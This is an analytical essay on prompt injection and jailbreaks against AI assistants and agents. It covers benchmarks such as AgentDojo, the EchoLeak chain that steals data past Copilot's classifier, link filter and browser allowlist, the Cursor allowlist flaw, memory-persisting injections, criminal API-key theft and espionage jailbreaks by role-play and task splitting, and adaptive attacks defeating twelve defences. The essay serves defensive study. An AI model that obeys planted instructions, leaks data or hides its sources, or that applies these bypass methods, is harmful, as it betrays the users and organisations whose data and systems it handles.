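Wording already made a large difference in 2024. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared four phrasings of the same attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o. The paper's own phrasing, "Important message", clearly beat the older ones. It presented the attacker's task as something urgent that the agent had to do before the user's request. Without any names, the message achieved the attacker's goal in 45.8% of test cases. Adding the correct names of the user and the model raised this only to 47.7%. A wrong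 name roughly halved the success rate, to 23.2% for the user's name and 23.7% for the model's.

Later attacks look much more like ordinary work. OpenAI describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. Its to-do list mixes innocent tasks with ones involving an employee's name and address. The email claims that the recipient's AI assistant has permission to submit these details to a compliance system, which belongs to the attacker. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. The user also told the model to check every source that might contain relevant information, which suited the attack unusually well.

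A filter struggles with this email because almost every sentence in it could appear in a genuine one. The email is malicious because the compliance system is fake and the sender has no authority to give the assistant permission, but the text reveals neither fact. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Lists of forbidden phrases help even less, since an attacker can always rephrase.

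A stricter filter also flags more ordinary emails. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails, one of which contains an injection, and the filter catches 90% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails. It will flag about 100 ordinary emails and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the attack. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

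### A chatbot that reads web pages

Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, in 2023. Users could open it in a sidebar of the Edge browser and let it read the page they were visiting. The researchers placed instructions in a part of a web page's code that the browser does not display. The instructions told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion.

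In one test session, a tester posing as a journalist began by asking a chatbot about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the tester's plans and work. The tester eventually shared an article and a name. The chatbot replied with a flattering invitation and a link that encoded the name, so a click would have revealed it to the attacker. The researchers had given the chatbot a goal but no persuasion techniques, and it supplied those itself. The researchers had in mind a government trying to identify journalists or whistle-blowers.

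At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but the same kind of prompt worked when it came from a web page. Greshake and colleagues wrote that effective mitigations were lacking. An obvious first step was to screen retrieved text as well, and by 2025 Microsoft was doing this in its office assistant.

### EchoLeak, from planted email to stolen data

That assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, answers questions using an employee's emails, messages and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the employee a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it from Aim Labs' account.

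1. The attacker sends an email that contains only text. Ordinary spam and malware filters have little reason to stop it. Microsoft's classifier for injections, known as XPIA, could have blocked it, but the attacker phrased the instructions as a normal request to the employee and the classifier missed them.

2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email and places it in the same prompt as confidential company documents. A rule that kept outside emails apart from internal documents would have ended the attack at this point.

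3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive details in its prompt and writes them into a web address on the attacker's server. A model that reliably treated the email as information would have ignored the instructions.

4. Copilot's output filter checks the answer for links to outside sites. The filter could have removed the link, but it recognised only the usual notation, and the attacker had made Copilot use another. The attack would now succeed if the employee clicked.

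5. The attacker removes the need for a click by having Copilot present the address as the location of an image. The chat window loads images automatically, and each request for an image sends the full address, including the stolen details. Turning off automatic loading would have stopped this version.

6. The browser checks the address against a list of sites from which Copilot's page may load material. The attacker's server is not on the list, so a direct request fails. But the list includes a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and the attacker sends the request through it. A shorter list, or a Teams service that refused unknown addresses, would have stopped the leak.

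The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. The employee would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image.

Three of Microsoft's safeguards failed because the attacker could achieve the same effect in a form that each one accepted. The XPIA classifier looked for text that resembled an injection, the output filter looked for links in a particular notation, and the browser looked for unapproved sites. The second and third steps of the attack needed no such workaround because they used Copilot as Microsoft had designed it.

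Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the unusual type of link from incoming outside content. This closes the route by which the data left. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. These keep the attacker's text out of the prompt, but Copilot's answers may then omit useful emails. Neither change helps the model distinguish an instruction from a quotation, so an attacker who found another way in and another way out could try the same idea again.

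EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the international register of software flaws. GCVE (2025), a public database that reproduces the entry, dates its publication to 11 June 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5. Both agreed that the attacker needed no privileges and no action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that the attacker might also alter some data. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation.

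That last entry weakens Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a working product. The researchers who discovered it reported it privately, and nobody is known to have used it against a victim. The method was not entirely new either. Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, describes it as an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Those leaks depended on someone clicking a link. EchoLeak removed the need for a click, although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question.

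### Browser agents and coding agents

Copilot could not send emails, so an attacker using EchoLeak had to extract the data through an image. Agents that can take actions give attackers more direct options.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Security researchers soon showed that a few words in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate it, according to Fortune (2025). Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser and argued that all AI browsers are vulnerable. Because a browser agent may have access to the user's logged-in accounts, a hidden instruction could lead it to share private emails or transfer money.

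OpenAI responded with several partial measures. One, Safe Url, checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned during the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the check to pages that Atlas visits and bookmarks. The company also advised users to browse while logged out when possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give the agent specific instructions, The Decoder reports. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

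Attacks on coding tools changed in a similar way. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions planted in a comment in a software package could influence the code GitHub Copilot suggested. The method was unreliable, especially in large programs, and the developer still had to accept the suggestion. Newer coding agents run commands on the developer's computer themselves.

Cursor, a code editor with such an agent, offered an automatic mode in which the agent could run only commands on an approved list. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, published on 14 January 2026, reports that some commands built into the command line ran without being on the list and without asking the user. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the agent run these commands and change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. An approved command would then behave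 differently from what the user expected when approving it. The attacker might be able to read or alter the developer's files and disrupt the machine.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. GitHub, which handled the report, rated it 7.2 out of 10 and considered the attack difficult to carry out. NVD had not added a rating. GitHub's rating isn't directly comparable with those for EchoLeak because it uses a newer version of the scoring system. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708*, CISA reported no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack, but that it could give them total control of the affected software.

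In both EchoLeak and the Cursor case, the attacker used something the operator had already approved, a Teams service in the first and trusted commands in the second. Putting an item on an approved list doesn't establish what an attacker could make it do. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the security project OWASP, made a similar point at the Infosecurity Europe 2026 conference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, he observed that approved lists had made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on them.

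The two cases also differ in what the attacker needed. Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three. But the trifecta describes data theft, and an agent that can delete files or change settings can do harm without sending anything out. Fogel noted that researchers had already demonstrated attacks with only two of the three conditions.

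### Tool servers and stored memory

Many agents now get their tools from *tool servers*, programs that let any connected agent use functions such as searching a database or reading a calendar. An agent needs a description of each tool to determine when to use it. In AgentDojo, for instance, the software adds the documentation for every tool to the prompt. Whoever runs a tool server can therefore give the model text through both the tool descriptions and the results. A server run by an honest operator can also pass on an attack, because a tool that fetches web pages returns whatever an attacker has written there.

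The best indication of the risk in AgentDojo comes from its simulated office chat, where the agent read messages and web pages and the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. The attack achieved its goal in 92% of cases with GPT-4o. The tools were simulated, so the figure does not measure the security of any commercial tool server, but it suggests that an agent becomes easier to hijack as more of its information comes from untrusted sources.

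Stored memory lets an injection outlast the conversation in which it arrived. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 on a chat application they had built with GPT-4 and a simple store for notes. Planted text made the model save part of the attack as a note. The researchers then reset the model, and it behaved normally until the user asked about their last conversation. The model then read the note, and the attack resumed. The harmless payload made the model talk like a pirate, but a real attacker could store something worse. Removing the original web page would not be enough to stop the attack, because the victim would also have to find and delete the note.

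Debenedetti and colleagues describe a related possible attack that needs no permanent memory. If a user gives an agent several tasks in one long session, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task provides the tools the attack needs. A check of the agent's tools when the text first arrives would then show no way for the agent to do harm.

In another of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations, an email assistant read a planted message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded it to them. If the recipients had similar assistants, the injection could spread from inbox to inbox like a computer worm. This demonstration also used a mock application with prepared emails.

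### What AgentDojo tests, and why its attacks have aged

Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built AgentDojo in 2024 to measure how often attacks on agents work, which individual vulnerabilities can't show. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. An agent receives an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and uses simulated tools to complete it. The test inserts an attacker's text into what the tools return. This text might ask the agent to send a payment to a different account.

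The first version combined every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each simulation, a small program checks whether the attack succeeded, for example whether the money moved or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection could hijack the judge too.

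AgentDojo also records the share of user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. For most models in the 2024 tests, that share fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. An injection can therefore do damage even when the attacker's goal fails.

Some of the results depend heavily on the models of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones got confused and failed to carry out the attacker's task. GPT-4o never completed one of the attacker's travel tasks, which required it to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It often did only one of the two. A better agent might well do both, so a success rate of zero in 2024 doesn't prove that agents can resist the attack.

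The main attack is outdated for other reasons. "Important message" is a single public template, which the researchers used in every test and barely adapted to the task or the defence. Developers could have included it in the training of any model since June 2024. It also belongs to an older style of injection that openly presents the attacker's task as a new instruction. OpenAI reports that models have become less vulnerable to this style. A model that now resists the template could still be vulnerable to the restructuring email.

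Debenedetti and colleagues foresaw this problem. They wrote that a fixed set of attacks would be of limited use and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new ones. Even a very modest adaptation, choosing the best of their four phrasings for each test case, raised the attack success rate by another 10%. They also doubted some of the defences that did well in their own tests. Repeating the user's request after every tool call worked reasonably well against "Important message", but an attacker could tell the model to ignore later instructions. Restricting which tools the agent could use cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but it could not help when the user's task required the same tools as the attack.

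Researchers still use the environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a larger version with more than 900 combinations and tests automated attacks in it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models through all four settings to test whether the safest models still rank highest when the attack comes through a different channel. It sets the models' randomness to zero, which makes the comparison easier to repeat. However, the resulting rates are for a single attempt, and an attacker could send fifty differently worded emails.

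### Is the weakness structural?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its 2026 list for applications built on language models, published on 4 August, ranks prompt injection first for the third year in a row. According to a guide from the software vendor Respan, the 2026 edition attributes the problem to models receiving text as a single stream of tokens, with no enforced boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP recommends developers assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

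If OWASP is right, a developer can't patch this weakness the way Cursor patched the gap in its approved list. The argument is strong for current models, but it doesn't prove that a model with an enforced boundary is impossible. Debenedetti and colleagues thought in 2024 that resisting stronger attacks would probably take a breakthrough of that sort.

OpenAI accepts that prompt injection will persist but is more hopeful about it. *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a type of social engineering, like the deception fraudsters use on people. The company expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such deception better than a human employee, but adds that using one may not always be feasible or affordable. In the meantime, it recommends the sort of limits a business places on a customer service worker who can issue refunds, which in practice is close to OWASP's advice.

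The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with online scams misleading. One important difference is that an employee who reads a fraudulent email, however convincing, knows that it is an email and not a message from the boss. A model has to work out from the text which words came from its operator, and the attacker has written some of that text. Greater intelligence should help the model notice that a compliance system looks suspicious, but it would help less if the attacker could make planted text indistinguishable from the operator's.

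Still, the missing boundary between instructions and data can't explain why some models resist attacks so much better than others. Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL both read instructions and data as one sequence, yet their results in Gray Swan's tests were far apart. Training and the safeguards around a model evidently matter a great deal. Whether Gemini's 2.3% attack success rate is low enough depends on how many people an attacker can target. If the rate carried over to real inboxes, an attacker who ran such a series of attacks on each of 1,000 employees would succeed with about 23 of them.

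OWASP ranks prompt injection first mainly on the basis of expert opinion. On the number of recorded incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten. Cyber Security News reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, but gave this data a weight of only about 25%. A vote among practitioners counted for the other 75%.

OWASP attributes the low count to companies' efforts to fight injection, which leave fewer clear cases for public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because attackers have so far found easier ways to make money. Some cases may also be classified as "excessive agency", OWASP's term for systems that can take damaging actions because they have too much freedom. That category rose from sixth place to third, and its definition includes actions that follow from manipulated output. An incident in which planted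 text led an agent to delete a company's files could reasonably go under either heading.

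## What attackers do outside the laboratory

OWASP can count only incidents that someone noticed and recorded. Providers and security companies can also watch for malicious use directly, and some follow the forums where criminals advertise tools. Recorded incidents and direct observations of malicious use are both scarcer than demonstrations by researchers. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day in August 2025 on products vulnerable to prompt injection, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Rehberger's reports show that the products had weaknesses, but not that anyone had exploited those weaknesses against a victim.

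### Injected text on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, used a program to search 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. After reviewers discarded tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

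Further examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose. The figures below add up to more than the total because one injection can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
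| Restricting the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Few of these injections look like crimes. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written 81% of the injections themselves, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments. Outsiders planting text on other people's pages, the attack usually studied in research on indirect injection, were rare. The most common template asks the model for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues classify such requests as offensive, but a site owner who wants to spoil an unwelcome scraper's data would probably call them defensive.

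Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported similar findings in April 2026. It used a list of phrases to find candidates, classified them with its Gemini model and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote something or keep AI agents away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some contained instructions to delete the user's files. Google judged that these came mostly from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

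Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Much of the injected text is older than the current interest in agents. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up their pages in the Internet Archive, 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

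The methods of both searches limit what they can show about how sophisticated the injections are. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections directly told the model to abandon its task, and that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. But a search for phrases typical of direct commands will mostly find direct commands, and would probably have missed the restructuring email that fooled ChatGPT. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed disguised, non-English and new kinds of injection.

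Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. This inference is weak because site owners copy jokes and anti-scraping tricks from one another, and the most popular templates in Khodayari and colleagues' collection would be of little use to a criminal gang.

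### Fraudulent adverts and planted memories

A few injections had a clearer commercial motive. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam page selling "military glasses", with hidden text that told any AI advert checker to approve it. The page contained 24 attempts, which used invisible text, several languages, encoded instructions and commands split into pieces. Labels in the page's code numbered the attempts, as if someone had worked through a list of published tricks. The page was more elaborate than almost anything in the web-wide searches, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working advert checker.

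Unit 42's severity ratings should be read with some care. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks, and it rates severity by what the attacker wants. A hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", although it could do damage only if the system could delete the database and obeyed a bare command from a stranger. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the attacker intents in Unit 42's data. Google saw similar commands and thought they were unlikely to succeed.

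Microsoft (2026) found a less obvious kind of manipulation in email traffic. Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites or send the link by email. Clicking it opens the user's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and outside data would not stop the attack, because the request arrives as the user's own message.

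Over 60 days, Microsoft identified 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses, including one security vendor. The technique required almost no skill because companies could use free software, which its makers promoted as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, so the count of prompts does not show how many people were affected. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked.

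### How often the injections work

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections from their collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed commercial models did so in five of 800 runs, while small open models did so in 8% of runs when given the page as plain text. Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the markup that would show that the site had hidden the words.

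The format that included the full server response had the lowest rate, 0.2%, but this doesn't mean it made models resistant. In about a quarter of those runs, the model produced no usable answer, usually because the input was too long. In six runs across the experiment, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

These rates apply to crude injections and a harmless task. The models had no tools, and an attack could count as successful if the summary came out in German. A well-written injection aimed at a particular agent might succeed much more often, and could cost the victim money.

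Criminals have carried out such attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking group labelled GTG-50020. The group had earlier broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, and demanded or hoped to earn $1.5 to $2.5 million for one victim's data. It then put malicious instructions into material processed by an AI company's automated evaluation system, and the system sent the group the credentials it held. These included the company's API keys for several model providers, which let software use a provider's models at the key owner's expense.

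The group used the stolen keys to continue its attacks. In a later campaign, it tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, adapting them slightly for each. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which it never got. Anthropic also saw several groups use prompt injection to steal API keys from services built on LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different models.

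This is much stronger evidence of criminal success than the web searches, and it comes from a provider that could see what happened to the keys. But the account gives no success rate for the thirty companies, so it doesn't show how widely the method works. The evaluation system also met all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

### Tools for sale

In August 2026 the security site eSecurity Planet reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. The article, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), drew on research that the email security company Proofpoint had published in July. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injections.

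The email tool writes instructions in the same colour as the background, a trick that researchers had discussed for years. One PDF tool puts an instruction in a part of the file that, as Proofpoint points out, an agent might never process. The calendar tool is more promising for an attacker because some mail programs add an invitation to the calendar before the recipient accepts it. An assistant asked to summarise the day's meetings may then read the injection without any mistake by the user. Sellers also plan to place injections in web adverts, where agents visiting legitimate sites would encounter them.

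An advert shows that a seller expects to find buyers, but not that the tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint had not yet seen attackers use hidden-text injections regularly or at large scale, but expected to in the coming months. Proofpoint sells email security, so it has an interest in predicting more attacks, which makes its admission that they were still rare more persuasive.

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) concludes that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages, and have taken up fully autonomous hacking less than expected. Criminals who lack the skill to get what they want from a model can hire someone who has it. Sophos, another security company, has seen more forum posts since January 2026 seeking people who can put AI to use for others, including prompt engineers.

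### How attackers get help from a model

Public evidence about jailbreaks by real attackers depends heavily on what providers disclose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described an extortion campaign run with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI.

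In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known case. It said that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored, had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made the main decisions. The operators got the model to help by posing as a security firm running legitimate tests and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked routine. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

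Role-play and splitting a request into parts were both old techniques, but they still worked on a leading commercial model in late 2025. They are especially effective in security work because an honest tester and a spy may ask for the same scan of the same kind of server, and the model has no way to verify that the target has given permission.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of organising an attack among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. A single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. Publicly available software now provides much of what is needed to coordinate the agents.

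These accounts and Rapid7's description of criminals using AI for routine tasks may both be accurate. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and states that they are not typical, so most criminals could be drafting phishing emails while a few run large groups of agents.

The activist ran the campaign for a month on API keys stolen from other customers, rotating them so that the malicious requests were mixed with the owners' own. This weakens account-level monitoring, because providers can still detect a sudden change in an account's behaviour but can no longer assume that each account has one user. If a provider blocks the account, it cuts off an innocent customer, and the attacker moves to the next key.

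Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards against it. This could be because the safeguards worked, because attackers could get enough help from the older models, or because they had not had long to try the new ones.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones more in their ability to coordinate AI systems than in their technical skill. Anthropic (2025) calls its safeguards "generally effective", but it cannot tell from the accounts it caught how many it missed. Some of the banned users may also never have needed a jailbreak, because models readily help with many tasks that are harmful only if the user has bad intentions.

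### Field attacks and laboratory attacks compared

Injections on public web pages are simpler than laboratory attacks. Each is a single message, and its writer doesn't know which model will read it or what tools that model will have. Most site owners paste in a sentence and leave it there for years, whereas researchers use programs to rewrite an injection hundreds of times against a chosen target.

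GTG-50020 knew enough about its first victim's evaluation system to find a weakness, then reused the method on other companies with small changes. Automation let it try one good idea on many targets quickly, whereas laboratory programs more often search for an idea that works on a single target.

The jailbreaks behind the espionage cases were also simple, as far as Anthropic has described them. The operators needed a plausible story and a sensible division of labour. They did not need a universal jailbreak, because they wanted help with one kind of work and could present it as legitimate. The skill went into the software around the model, which assigned tasks to agents, kept records between sessions and fed results into the next attack. A benchmark that measures how often a model answers forbidden questions would capture little of this.

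Real attackers did more damage than researchers do in laboratory tests, which usually stop when a simulated payment goes through or a model answers a forbidden question. Criminals using Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. The model's help was only one cause of such losses, and stolen passwords were often another. Still, judging attackers by how clever their prompts are would badly underestimate them.

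### Does the field really lag?

Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little incentive to switch to prompt injection while deceiving people still works so well. Most of the data thefts that Anthropic linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters began with compromised credentials, so the thieves didn't need to trick an email assistant into revealing a password.

Until recently, hijacking an agent also brought little reward. Google notes that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. It expects more capable agents to be better targets and automation to lower the cost of attacking them. The theft of API keys suggests that this change has begun. Attackers can resell the keys or use them to get free computing power for further attacks, and the traffic appears to come from the keys' owner.

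But some of the apparent lag may come from where people look. An attacker with a carefully written injection has little reason to leave it on a public page for Common Crawl to collect. They can email it to one company, or show it only to visitors that appear to be AI agents. A successful attack can also go unreported because the victim doesn't notice it. EchoLeak would have gone unnoticed in this way, and a biased recommendation looks like any other.

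Providers' reports also give an incomplete picture of attacks. Anthropic selects striking cases to publish, and can see only what people do with its own models. Providers can't observe attackers who run open models on their own computers. Companies that sell protection tend to overstate attacks, while victims may prefer to keep quiet about them. These biases could partly cancel out, but nobody has the data to show that they do.

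Email provides the best evidence that the lag is at least partly real. Microsoft and Proofpoint both examine the channel a serious attacker would probably use, and both would benefit from announcing a wave of criminal injections. Microsoft instead found businesses promoting themselves, and Proofpoint found tools on sale but little use of them. Their searches would miss an email that reads like ordinary office correspondence, so these findings are better evidence against mass campaigns than against a few skilled attackers with chosen targets.

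## Why defences fail when the attacker adapts

The defender must choose a defence before the attack arrives. A skilled attacker with a chosen target can then probe that defence, see what it blocks and look for something it lets through, which most people who plant text on web pages never do. Until developers update the defence, it stays the same while the attacker keeps adapting.

### An average and a maximum

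A static evaluation measures the average success rate of many attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a tester tries 100 known tricks on each of ten dessert recipes that the cooking assistant is meant to protect, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Exactly one trick works on each recipe, a different one each time. Ten attempts succeed, so the attack success rate per attempt is 1%.

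Now suppose an attacker wants the trifle recipe and can make 100 attempts. The attacker tries every trick on the list and finds the one that works. The same is true of the other nine desserts, so the success rate per dessert is 100%, although neither the assistant nor the tricks have changed. If the attacker could try only 20 of the tricks, chosen at random, they would succeed on about 20% of the desserts.

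In symbols, let $s_D(t,a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ reaches its goal on task $t$ against defence $D$, and 0 if it does not. For a set of tasks $T$ and a fixed list of attacks $L$, the two rates are

$$\text{static} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|L|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{a \in L} s_D(t,a), \qquad \text{adaptive} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\;\max_{a \in A_B(D,t)} s_D(t,a).$$

$A_B(D,t)$ is the set of attacks that an attacker can find and try against defence $D$ on task $t$ within a budget $B$. Unlike the list $L$, this set depends on $D$, because the attacker uses the defence's behaviour to choose what to try next. A defence can therefore block every attack in $L$, for an attack success rate of 0%, and still fail against an attack outside $L$.

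Developers can get a misleadingly low static rate by accident. A detector trained on public attacks that also appear in the test may learn little beyond their phrasing. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

### Twelve defences, tested again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations released a test of 12 defences, which they published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They drew on four kinds of attack and used the methods they thought most likely to break each defence.

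Three of the four methods were automated versions of the propose-and-score loop used in jailbreak searches. The gradient method was used only against RPO. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacker model had 32 sessions per test case, with five attempts in each. In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth method was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

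| Defence | How it works | Main automated attack | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Search | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | – | 98% |
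| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | – | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | Search | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Search | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Search | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 0% | 71% |
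| Model Armor | Detector | Search | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the tests differed. The jailbreak defences were tested on HarmBench requests, and most of the injection defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The figures for the four detectors come from an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON from one running on Llama 3.3 70B.

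The low success rates of static attacks are also due in large part to the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's standard attack template never succeeded, even with no defence, so a useless defence tested this way would have appeared to give perfect protection. The search attack succeeded on 75% of the same undefended cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference against either attack. The template succeeded 28% of the time with it and 30% without it, and the search attack succeeded 99% of the time with it and 100% without it.

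Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompts add no robustness, but their own results show some benefit. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. They expect that a bigger budget would break these combinations of model and defence too. That is plausible because they ran only one search per case, but it is still a prediction.

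People did better than the search program. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of contestants could independently attempt a scenario, while the program had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

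The contest also gave an example of the gap between the average attack and the best one. Contestants broke one scenario that used Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, although only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model's reasoning setting.

### How each type of defence failed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching make the user's request stand out, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. The successful attacks instead presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do first to help the user, such as completing an access check. A model that pays more attention to the user's request then has more reason to carry out the fake step. RPO uses a prompt computed to block a collection of known jailbreaks, but the attacker model found a fictional framing that the prompt didn't stop.

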